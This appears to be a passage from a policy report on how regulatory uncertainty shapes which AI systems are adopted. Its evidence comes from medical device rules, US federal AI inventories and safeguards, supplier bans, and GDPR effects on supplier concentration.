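Reports of serious harm did not rise significantly after the first kind of move, and they fell after the second. Rogers argues that firms took more care because they had lost the defense in court that FDA clearance used to give them, which left them more exposed to lawsuits. The safety gains were concentrated in larger firms, which can't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, after the defense was already gone, had no detectable effect on safety.

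These results probably don't extend to the newest medical AI. Rogers studied established device types, and argues that easing review early, when nobody yet knows how a device can fail, may increase risk. Many AI developers are also young companies with few assets to lose in a lawsuit. Light rules are easier to justify for a mature program from a large supplier.

Testing rules can also reduce uncertainty for the hospital that buys the product. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2015, revised 2018), Grennan and Town examined coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold an artery open, from 2004 to 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, while the private bodies that certified devices in the EU checked only safety. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months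 earlier.

But European doctors knew less about the stents they were implanting. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents and only 20% of those sold in the EU alone. The trials of the approved stents also had 4.7 times as many patients. While a stent was in American trials, European hospitals' use of it grew and became steadier, which suggests that their doctors were learning from the results. Their use of other stents did not change in either way.

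Grennan and Town then estimated the benefits of different amounts of testing. The American requirement was statistically indistinguishable from the best one, and the EU would have gained 5% to 8% from requiring at least six more months of trials. Such a requirement gives hospitals choosing between unfamiliar products information that no individual buyer would pay to produce, though a developer might see it only as a cost. Doctors learned almost nothing from using stents routinely, because nobody systematically linked the stents to patients' outcomes. If monitoring after sale had been as informative as trials and cost nothing, the gain would have been 19%.

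Stents stay the same after a trial, but a developer can update an AI model every month. A hospital might therefore learn less from a long trial of one version, and monitoring matters more.

### European approvals after the AI Act proposal

The EU AI Act, proposed in April 2021, created new uncertainty for developers of medical AI in Europe. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) used six years of data to compare AI medical device approvals, patent filings, and venture capital for health care start-ups before and after the announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed in data from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

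The finding is good evidence against a sudden collapse in approvals, but it can't rule out a slower effect. Devices take time to design, test and certify, so many of those approved in the first year or two were probably in development before the proposal. If a company dropped an idea in 2021, the effect on approvals would appear only years later, if at all. The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation also began to apply in May 2021, a month after the proposal, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

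Device makers had less reason to worry than other AI companies because they were already used to outside review, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements for their products were years away.

According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, the claim that Europe's device rules slow innovation rested until recently largely on manufacturers' own reports. As with surveys of executives, these complaints may be sincere without showing how much the rules affected innovation.

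### When suppliers fear lawsuits

Uncertainty about liability can also reduce medical developers' choice of products, even when device rules stay the same. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case from around 1990. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, the much richer chemical company that had supplied Vitek's polymer. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Large suppliers became worried about every kind of implant, and many stopped selling materials to implant makers.

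Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices, even with jaw and breast implants left out. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers. Chemical companies' own patenting of polymers did not fall, because implants were a small part of their business.

In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they did not help to design or make the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later, and never rose above its normal level to make up for the lost years. In Stokey's model, firms waiting for a tax reform invest in a burst once they learn the outcome. The lack of a similar burst in patenting suggests that the lawsuits prevented some inventions rather than just delaying them. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost at $4.1 billion a year or more.

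The lawsuits increased both suppliers' expected costs and their uncertainty, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from uncertainty alone. The same mechanism could still apply to AI. A company that sells a general-purpose model to many industries may earn little from medicine and fear a large claim if a hospital's diagnostic tool fails. It could forbid medical use in its contracts, and the small firms that build medical tools on its model would lose their main component. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen.

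Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves have had a more limited effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major case, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit an FDA application for the same type of product. Its applications recovered soon afterwards, and its work on other types of product did not slow. The devices firms introduced during and after the litigation were safer than their earlier ones.

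The difference may be that a manufacturer whose main business is medical devices has to improve its product to stay in the market, whereas a chemical company can leave. If so, liability should make medical AI safer when it falls on firms that depend on health care, but reduce the supply when the firms can easily leave the market.

### What hospitals use

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic record systems, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Eighty percent of hospitals used models from the developer of their record system, 52% used models from other companies, and 50% used models they had built. The most common use was predicting risks for patients already in the hospital. Use for billing grew by 25 percentage points in a year, and use for scheduling grew by 16.

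Generative AI, which can draft a visit note or summarize a patient's chart, spread even faster. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their record systems in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* gives the newest national figures, from a survey of 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025, and reports that generative AI had overtaken predictive AI.

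This pattern partly fits the idea that hospitals prefer systems that attract less scrutiny. Covington notes that the FDA has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, which doesn't have to pass the four tests. But hospitals would probably choose note-writing tools even if every device rule were clear. The tools save doctors time, a wrong draft is easier to catch than a missed diagnosis, and a hospital can cancel them if they don't work well.

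Hospitals' use of risk prediction is harder to explain as a way to avoid device rules. The FDA considers software a device if it raises an alarm for sepsis, or uses hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen to warn that a patient is getting worse. Predicting inpatient risk is hospitals' most common use of predictive AI, so being close to the line between device and non-device software has not kept them from using it. One likely reason is that device law puts most of its duties on the maker, so a hospital that turns on a model in its record system can leave the supplier to work out whether it is a device. The overall usage figures don't show how many of these models the FDA has reviewed.

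Which AI system a hospital gets also depends heavily on its size and suppliers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 86% of hospitals in a larger hospital system used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The figure was 90% for customers of the leading health record vendor and 50% for other hospitals, partly because the vendor bundles models with its record system. All these hospitals are subject to the same FDA rules, so uncertainty about those rules can't by itself explain such large gaps.

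Diagnostic tools that read scans are difficult to compare because these surveys focus on AI inside the record system. Such tools are devices under the first test, regardless of how the FDA interprets the other three. Their legal category is therefore clearer than that of a program that recommends a drug, but their developers may still not know what evidence the agency will want.

### Who tests, who pays and who is liable

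Hospitals are testing more of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% of hospitals with machine learning in their record systems checked the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2024, up from 62.6% in 2023. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after launch. These figures are self-reported and don't distinguish quick checks from careful studies.

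Local tests matter because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly on another's patients. They also produce the kind of information that was missing for European stents. A hospital that uses a model for years without comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes may learn as little about the model as European doctors learned about those stents.

Payment gives hospitals another reason to start with administrative tools. Hospitals earn money from procedures and usually have to absorb the cost of equipment. Billing software can bring in revenue directly, while a diagnostic program has to save staff time or attract patients to pay for itself, unless an insurer pays extra for it. Arnold & Porter describe insurance coverage as a key obstacle for wearable health devices, and it is unclear whether the FDA's looser policy will change that. Hospitals can face this uncertainty about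 payment even when a product's status under device law is clear.

Arnold & Porter also expect liability for malfunctions and misread results to remain an issue whether or not a product needs FDA review. A 2008 Supreme Court decision blocks many state-law claims over devices that pass the FDA's most demanding review, but exempt programs do not have this protection. Because the exemption depends on the doctor making the final decision, a patient harmed by a bad recommendation would probably sue the doctor and the hospital as well as the developer.

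A hospital choosing between two antibiotic tools might find the one exempt from device rules cheaper and easier to obtain, but it would have to rely more on its own evidence if something went wrong. In 2024, 43% of hospitals using machine learning did not report testing most of their models for bias.

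## Which AI systems do public bodies choose when the rules on them keep changing?

US federal agencies reported 69% more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), although the White House replaced the rules on agency AI in between. The rule changes seem to have had little effect on how much agencies use AI. They have more clearly affected which systems agencies label as risky and, since early 2026, whose models they can buy.

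### How a public body's choice differs from a firm's

Unlike a private lender, which can use any software that the law doesn't forbid, a public body usually needs a law that authorizes what it does, and a court may later find that law inadequate. The Dutch government had passed legislation specifically for SyRI, a system that combined personal data from several agencies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system picked people out. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

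Public bodies also take longer than firms to buy AI systems. A small firm can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon, while a US agency has to follow federal purchasing rules, use cloud services with a government security authorization and get separate approval to run the system. A major change to the system typically reopens that approval. Getting permission to survey the public about the tool may take another six to nine months. Budgeting begins a year and a half before the financial year, so the model and the rules on it may have changed by the time the money arrives.

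Officials also have to keep records that private firms don't. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, asking a chatbot a question doesn't by itself create a federal record, but relying on the answer in a decision may. This gives staff a small reason to use AI for drafts rather than decisions.

A benefits office has more reason to wait than a lender does, because it has no competitors and gives up no profit by waiting. Delay hurts its applicants, while its officials take the blame if a new system fails. However, current and former federal technologists told Brookings in interviews that supportive managers and White House directives gave staff protection to experiment. Political pressure can push an agency to adopt new systems much as competition pushes a firm.

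### What the US rules have required since 2024

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for most civilian agencies. Its March 2024 memo required minimum safeguards for AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. By December 1, 2024, an agency had to put the safeguards in place, stop using the system, or obtain a waiver or a one-year extension, according to Mintz (2024). Agencies most often asked for more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work to reduce emerging risks, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. OMB also considered whether switching a system off would interrupt a critical service.

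The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025. The White House (2025) presented the change as removing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", but much of the old structure survived. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes how OMB merged the separate categories for rights and safety into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. The new deadline for meeting these requirements was April 3, 2026.

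The most important change was to the test for which systems need safeguards. A system is now high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Suppose a benefits officer reads a fraud score along with the applicant's file before stopping a payment. The score probably influences her significantly, so the 2024 safeguards would have applied. But she can say the file was her principal basis, and then the 2025 safeguards don't apply.

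The new test is less strict than the old one, and it may be harder to apply. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that it is much easier to determine whether a system is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, uses the easier test and covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Before using one, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels with increasing duties. The score depends on the department's own answers, but a department can't avoid the directive just because a human signs the decision.

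Later US changes have dealt with suppliers more than with the people AI affects. A second memo in April 2025 covered purchasing, and Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* notes the strong preference for American-made AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles".

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, then took two rounds of public comment to turn that order into a contract clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the GSA cut the list of unbiased principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government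 can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said could mean very different things to different people. The clause is less strict than earlier drafts, but a supplier still can't tell in advance which answers would fail the test. The GSA issued it ahead of formal rulemaking, so the terms could change again. Four days after the clause became mandatory, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Defense Department had issued its own purchasing guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

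Other changes in 2026 made it easier to use AI without the full safeguards. In August the government's personnel office wrote that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). A private employer in Colorado using similar software may owe applicants notices and explanations from January. In October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*), so staff there can no longer assume that a prohibited use will stay prohibited.

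Executive Order 14434 renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order did not change existing regulations or contracts, so it did not alter any safeguard.

### What the inventories contain

Most agencies must publish an annual list of their AI uses. The lists leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic research, so they cover little military AI. The 2025 lists contain 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculated an increase of 105% from a 2024 count of 1,757. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 2024 total as roughly 2,133, which yields the 69% increase that Brookings reports.

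Even the lower figure overstates the growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency was reporting more of its research, not using much more AI. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%.

NASA's entries also made science the most common purpose, followed by administration, IT, law enforcement, and health and medical uses. The mix depends heavily on each department's work:

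| Department | Main use that Brookings examined | Share of the department's AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Law enforcement | 54% |
| Social Security Administration | Benefits and service delivery | 52% |
| Veterans Affairs | Health and medical services | 45% |
| Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 36% |
| Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 20% |

Nearly 60% of the AI uses whose stage was known were pilots or still in development. Small-scale pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards, which gives public bodies a reason to keep risky systems in pilots, but a field growing this fast would have many pilots anyway.

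In 2025, agencies marked 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact, down from the 16.5% they marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024. Part of the fall is due to NASA, which has hundreds of research projects and one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. Much of the rest is probably due to the narrower test. Agencies put 110 uses in a new category for those presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and many said this was because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Counting those 110 as high-impact would raise the share for all agencies to 15.4%.

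Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared under the same name in both years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses. Some of the 32 help FBI field offices triage threats. Eight others gained the label for the first time.

Offices sometimes disagreed about whether the same or similar tools were high-impact. Within DHS, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marked tools as not high-impact when their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) marked similar ones as high-impact. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one of them called it high-impact. These offices had the same memo and the same kind of lawyers, so the wording of the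 test is the most likely cause of the disagreement.

The inventories understate the use of ready-made tools. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report twenty common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code. An agency can therefore count a chatbot once even if thousands of people use it. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the individually listed uses.

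More than half of the entries don't list who built the system. Among those that do, contractors were involved in 72% of deployed uses and about half of those not yet deployed. Agencies may be building more systems themselves, or they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to put it into service.

Uncertainty may encourage agencies to choose chatbots, since they can easily cancel a subscription and need to report little about it. But price alone could explain the choice. In 2025 the GSA negotiated deals under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI offered agencies their models for $1 or less for a year.

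### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a year's notice of the April 2026 deadline for AI safeguards and had been preparing for similar ones since March 2024. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Completed the safeguard entries | Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
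| Moved a system back a stage or retired it | Veterans Affairs, for four high-impact uses |
| Removed the high-impact label | Environmental Protection Agency, for a records system; Energy, for two Copilot tools |
| Used a waiver | Energy, for a document-search tool |
| Posted no update in April | Transportation, Commerce, Justice, DHS, Health and Human Services |

Removing a high-impact label isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid the rules. The Energy Department may have been overcautious when it first marked Copilot as high-impact, because an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. The same may be true of the records system.

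The changes at DHS, which updated its list in July, three months late, are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already filled in. ICE moved a license plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries too. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year while the public list described it as still in development. But the Transportation Security Administration raised one screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired a system that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond.

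Almost no agency has used a waiver, the official way to skip a safeguard. For each waiver, the agency's chief AI officer must write a risk assessment for the specific system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Changing a system's label or calling it a pilot can take much less work, and CBP and ICE gave no reasons at all for doing so. The one waiver FedScoop found was for a tool that the Energy Department classified as not high-impact, so the tool probably didn't need one.

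Enforcement of the deadline was also weak. OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply, but DHS took until July to publish most of its missing entries. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 lists lacked some required information about safeguards. In the earlier model, the cheapest response for firms that expect few inspections is to do nothing until somebody asks. Agencies seem to behave similarly, and unlike firms they don't face fines.

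A completed entry doesn't prove that a system is safe. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its list showed that monitoring plans were still in progress and nobody had finished an independent review.

### When a supplier becomes unacceptable

In 2025 the GSA was promoting $1 offers to agencies from companies including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company, and the administration ordered agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software.

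The published lists show 25 uses of Claude, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services. This is probably an undercount, because agencies can report common chatbot uses as a group and Claude may be built into other companies' products. The Defense Department reportedly used Claude through a contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company. An agency or contractor that never bought from Anthropic could therefore still have to find and replace Claude.

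The ban soon looked less permanent. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* cites an April report that the administration was reconsidering it. An agency that had only paused its use of Claude might be able to switch it back on, but one that had already rebuilt its tools around another model couldn't recover the money it had spent. In June, however, the administration imposed export controls on some of Anthropic's newest models, then partly lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). It also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of a new model to government-approved partners.

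An agency can protect itself by buying a system that lets it replace the model. Suppose building an assistant around one supplier's model costs $1 million, and changing suppliers later costs $700,000. A flexible version costs $1.15 million to build, and changing its model costs $150,000. It costs $150,000 more upfront but saves $550,000 if the agency is forced to switch, so it is worth buying if the chance of that is above about 27%. Before 2026, few officials would have put the chance that high for an American supplier. The GSA's testing service, USAi, also makes it cheaper to compare replacements by giving agencies access to several companies' models.

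A supplier's political acceptability is a poor guide to safety. Brookings notes that the Pentagon formed a partnership with xAI although the company's model had generated sexualized images of children, which raised concerns across agencies. The ban on Anthropic followed a dispute over the company's limits on use, not a software failure. The ban gave agencies that dropped Claude no reason to check whether the replacement was better or worse.

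The government has also tried to reduce its own uncertainty about suppliers. On June 5, President Trump signed a national security memo to speed up the military's adoption of AI and revoke some Biden-era restrictions (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The memo also requires companies to get approval before altering models that the military uses (Chen, 2026, *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*). Commanders can then rely on a model's behavior staying the same, but security fixes may also have to wait for approval.

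### Unclear rules, or skills, budgets and old systems?

Agencies mostly blame practical problems for holding back their use of AI. In their 2025 compliance plans, they commonly cited poor data, weak IT infrastructure, limited resources and a lack of staff with AI skills, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). These barriers had barely changed since 2024, although OMB had replaced its memo in the meantime. The Energy Department repeated its earlier complaints almost word for word, including that staff couldn't use the latest tools because the services were awaiting security authorization. The department already knows what that authorization requires, so its complaint is about a slow procedure.

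Agencies submit these plans to OMB, which writes the rules, so they have some reason not to complain that the rules are unclear. But other evidence suggests that capacity matters more than unclear rules. Large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses in 2025, midsize agencies 48 and small ones five. All were under the same memo, and differences in their missions can explain only part of the gap. Fewer than 3% of the about 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 explicitly called for AI skills.

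Rapid change in AI also makes agencies hesitate, and clearer rules would not help with that. Brookings points out that a pilot may be obsolete before the agency can expand it. As in Tewari's model, this gives agencies a reason not to commit to today's system.

Unclear rules have the most influence on AI uses near the boundary of the high-impact category. Skills and budgets can't explain why two offices in one department classified the same tool differently. But a staff shortage makes it tempting to label a doubtful case as not high-impact, because the high-impact label requires testing, monitoring and an appeal process, which all need staff. Unclear rules and staff shortages therefore reinforce each other, and it is impossible to tell from the inventories how many of the 110 reclassified uses were honest readings of the test.

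Staff shortages can also weaken human review, the safeguard that the rules and many AI suppliers rely on most. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an official has time to glance at each AI recommendation but not to question it, the agency can still record that a person made the decision, and the system may therefore stay outside the high-impact category.

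## Does uncertainty favour large and established suppliers?

Uncertainty about rules probably pushes buyers towards large suppliers, but so do strict rules. The best evidence comes from website software rather than AI. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used fewer technology suppliers and kept Google's tools far more often than its rivals'. Most of that shift had faded by the end of the year. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of AI suppliers.

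### Why a buyer might prefer a large supplier

A supplier pays for much of its compliance work once, however many customers it has. If a new law requires $500,000 of testing and documentation, a supplier with 1,000 customers has to recover $500 from each, while one with ten customers has to recover $50,000 from each. This advantage comes from how strict the law is, and it would be just as large if everyone had known the cost for years.

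Uncertainty itself gives large suppliers a further advantage when they offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover a customer's legal losses. Suppose a lender knows that legal trouble over its loan-approval system will cost $100,000. A small supplier with $400,000 in assets can cover that, as can a large one. If the lender instead faces a 5% chance of a $2 million loss and a 95% chance of none, the average loss is still $100,000. But the small supplier could pay only $400,000 of the $2 million, so its promise is worth $20,000 on average, while the large supplier's is still worth $100,000.

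Based on expected loss alone, the lender would pay up to $80,000 more for the larger promise. It would pay more than that if an uncovered loss of $1.6 million could bankrupt it. The large supplier can absorb such losses if they don't all happen at once. An insurer could also cover the missing $1.6 million for the small supplier, which would remove most of the difference.

Checking a new supplier costs money. A bank, for example, has already reviewed the security, finances and contracts of the company that runs its email. It would have to pay for a similar review of a start-up, and it couldn't recover that cost if a new rule then made the start-up's product unusable. Large software companies can also add AI to programs their customers already own, which helps explain why about 80% of US hospitals that use predictive models get some of them from the developer of their record system.

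Firms can also justify a common choice more easily. If a regulator objects to a system that most banks use, a compliance officer can point out that other banks chose it too, but she would be alone in defending a little-known supplier.

### What websites did in 2018

Websites typically rely on outside companies to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and many of these companies receive visitors' personal data. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains that, under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for a violation with the supplier that handled the data, and users can sue the website for damages. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher. A website choosing a supplier in 2018 was therefore in much the same position as a deployer choosing an AI provider.

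Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023; working paper 2022) tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites by visiting each site repeatedly during 2018 while appearing to browse from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4, and about three quarters of the cuts came within days of the deadline.

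Johnson and colleagues looked at which supplier the sites dropped when they had used both the category leader and a rival but kept only one.

| Type of tool | Suppliers per site | Market concentration | Leading supplier | Sites that kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Down 24% | Up 25% | Google | 98.9% |
| Audience measurement | Down 11% | Up 6% | Google | 93.5% |
| Social media | Down 12% | Up 4% | Facebook | 87.2% |
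| Hosting | Down 10% | Up 2% | Google | 74.3% |
| Ads styled as articles | Down 15% | Down 5% | Taboola | 21.7% |

Concentration in the whole market rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, measured as the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Google's share of all links between sites and suppliers rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by 6%. Both companies still lost customers, and they gained share only because their rivals lost more. The proportion of sites using Facebook's tools, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

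Websites, rather than their visitors, seem to have made this choice. Concentration rose almost as much at sites without a tool for requesting consent (16.5%) as at sites with one (19.8%). Google and Facebook had also stayed out of the industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent, so websites had to do extra work to keep them. By the end of 2018, concentration in the whole market was back within 1% of its starting level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated.

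Peukert and colleagues found a much smaller shift. They followed more than 110,000 sites from May 2017 to November 2018 and adjusted for the trend before the law. Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, and concentration rose by 1.7%. Google gained in analytics (1.4 points) and advertising (0.4 points), where suppliers handle a lot of personal data, and lost 1.1 points in video. The data was collected from computers in California, so it may have missed changes that sites made only for European visitors. But the sample also included many less popular sites, so the other study's larger figure may be typical only of popular ones. Neither study had a clean control group, because the GDPR applied so widely that few websites were certain to be unaffected.

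*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) uses a small sample of 294 publishers, but it compares those subject to the law with a control group, up to December 2019. Both groups added trackers, but publishers under the GDPR ended up with about four fewer each than they would have had without it, a 15% reduction. Large providers also lost trackers, and concentration did not rise. The swing towards Google in 2018 may therefore have been a short-lived reaction to a deadline.

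### Whose profits fell

The cost of the GDPR seems to have fallen mostly on smaller firms, although the evidence has weakened with revision. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by the share of their industry's output that went to the EU. After 2018, profits at exposed firms fell by an average of 8% and sales by 2%. The fall in profits was almost twice as large at technology companies with fewer than 500 employees, while larger technology companies had no statistically significant fall in profits or sales.

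The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), is much more cautious. It covers 31 countries, leaves EU companies out of the main analysis and finds no significant change in profits across all industries. The most exposed information and communication firms lost 2.1% of their profits, but that effect was no longer significant from 2019. Small firms did worse than large ones when Frey and Presidente measured size by employees or assets, but not when they used sales. Their database contains too few small firms to settle the question, and they don't insist that the GDPR caused the losses.

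Their cost figures fit the first mechanism, in which suppliers pay for compliance once. One-off expenses rose at exposed technology firms, but ordinary operating costs did not. Companies that imported technology from EU suppliers also lost profits, so some suppliers probably passed on the cost. Small buyers may also suffer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that, among 5,790 affected websites, the small ones were more vulnerable.

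### How much of this is uncertainty?

The GDPR was both strict and unclear. National Board of Trade Sweden's *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025) attributes both regulatory uncertainty and high compliance costs to it. Decarolis and Firullo trace part of the uncertainty to national authorities that interpret the same text differently. Peukert and colleagues report that in 2018 firms also had little idea how authorities would calculate fines, and that many firms outside Europe couldn't tell whether the law covered them. Official guidance on that last question came six months after the law took effect.

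A later event in France helps separate the effects of uncertainty from those of strictness. In October 2020 the French data protection authority, CNIL, published final rules on the cookies websites use to track visitors. Sites had until April 1, 2021, to comply, so they knew what to do and by when. Johnson and colleagues found that sites cut their suppliers by 3.6% in the four weeks around the deadline, and that supplier concentration rose by 5.9%.

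Concentration rose by about 1.7% for each 1% cut in suppliers in 2021, compared with about 1.2% in 2018. If uncertainty had been the main reason to favour large suppliers, the figure should have been higher in 2018, when the rules were less clear. The comparison is rough, because sites had changed their mix of suppliers by 2021 and CNIL had recently fined Google and Amazon. But it shows that clear rules can also concentrate a market.

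The rebound during 2018 also points to strictness. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have relaxed as they stopped expecting penalties. The preference for Google faded while much of the law's meaning was still unsettled. Sites with few European visitors had also cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with mostly European visitors. They risked a fine based on their global revenue to serve a small part of their audience, so they seem to have been responding to the size of the penalty.

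After the GDPR, sites outside the EU with no European audience also cut their suppliers, although the law didn't apply to them. This is the best sign that uncertainty mattered, since some of these sites may have been unsure of the law's scope. But others may have found it cheaper to run one version of a site, or expected similar laws at home. The law's strictness probably explains most of the shift towards large suppliers, and the data can't show how much uncertainty added to it.

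### What AI contracts and insurance cover

A large AI supplier's indemnity is often narrower than a buyer might assume. In its Customer Copyright Commitment, announced in September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, if the customers had used the built-in filters. Google and OpenAI made similar promises that autumn. Copyright was a legal uncertainty, but a copyright indemnity doesn't cover the risks that worry some buyers more, such as unlawfully refusing loans for a lender or missing diagnoses for a hospital.

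For other losses, software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the lender in the example pays $50,000 a year, it would bear $1.95 million of a $2 million loss under that cap. Each supplier's promise would then be worth $2,500 on average, whether the supplier was a large firm or a start-up.

Suppliers have good reason to keep their promises narrow. Most disputes involve one customer at a time, but if a court rules that a popular hiring tool discriminates, every employer that uses it may claim at the same time. A thousand claims of $2 million would come to $2 billion. Even a large supplier can't average out this risk, because all its customers share it.

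Insurers face the same problem. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. If insurers adopt them, the small supplier in the example may be unable to insure its $1.6 million shortfall, and a large supplier that offers a full indemnity would keep its advantage. Specialist cover could reduce that advantage. The reinsurer Munich Re, for example, has insured guarantees of AI performance since 2018.

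Colorado's new law limits the indemnities a supplier can offer for discrimination. The National Law Review reports that, from January 1, 2027, a contract term is void if it indemnifies a provider or deployer for its own discrimination violations involving a covered system. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says companies should review their AI contracts immediately. According to the Colorado General Assembly's (2026) summary of an early version of the bill, it also sets out how fault is divided between providers and deployers in discrimination suits under existing law.

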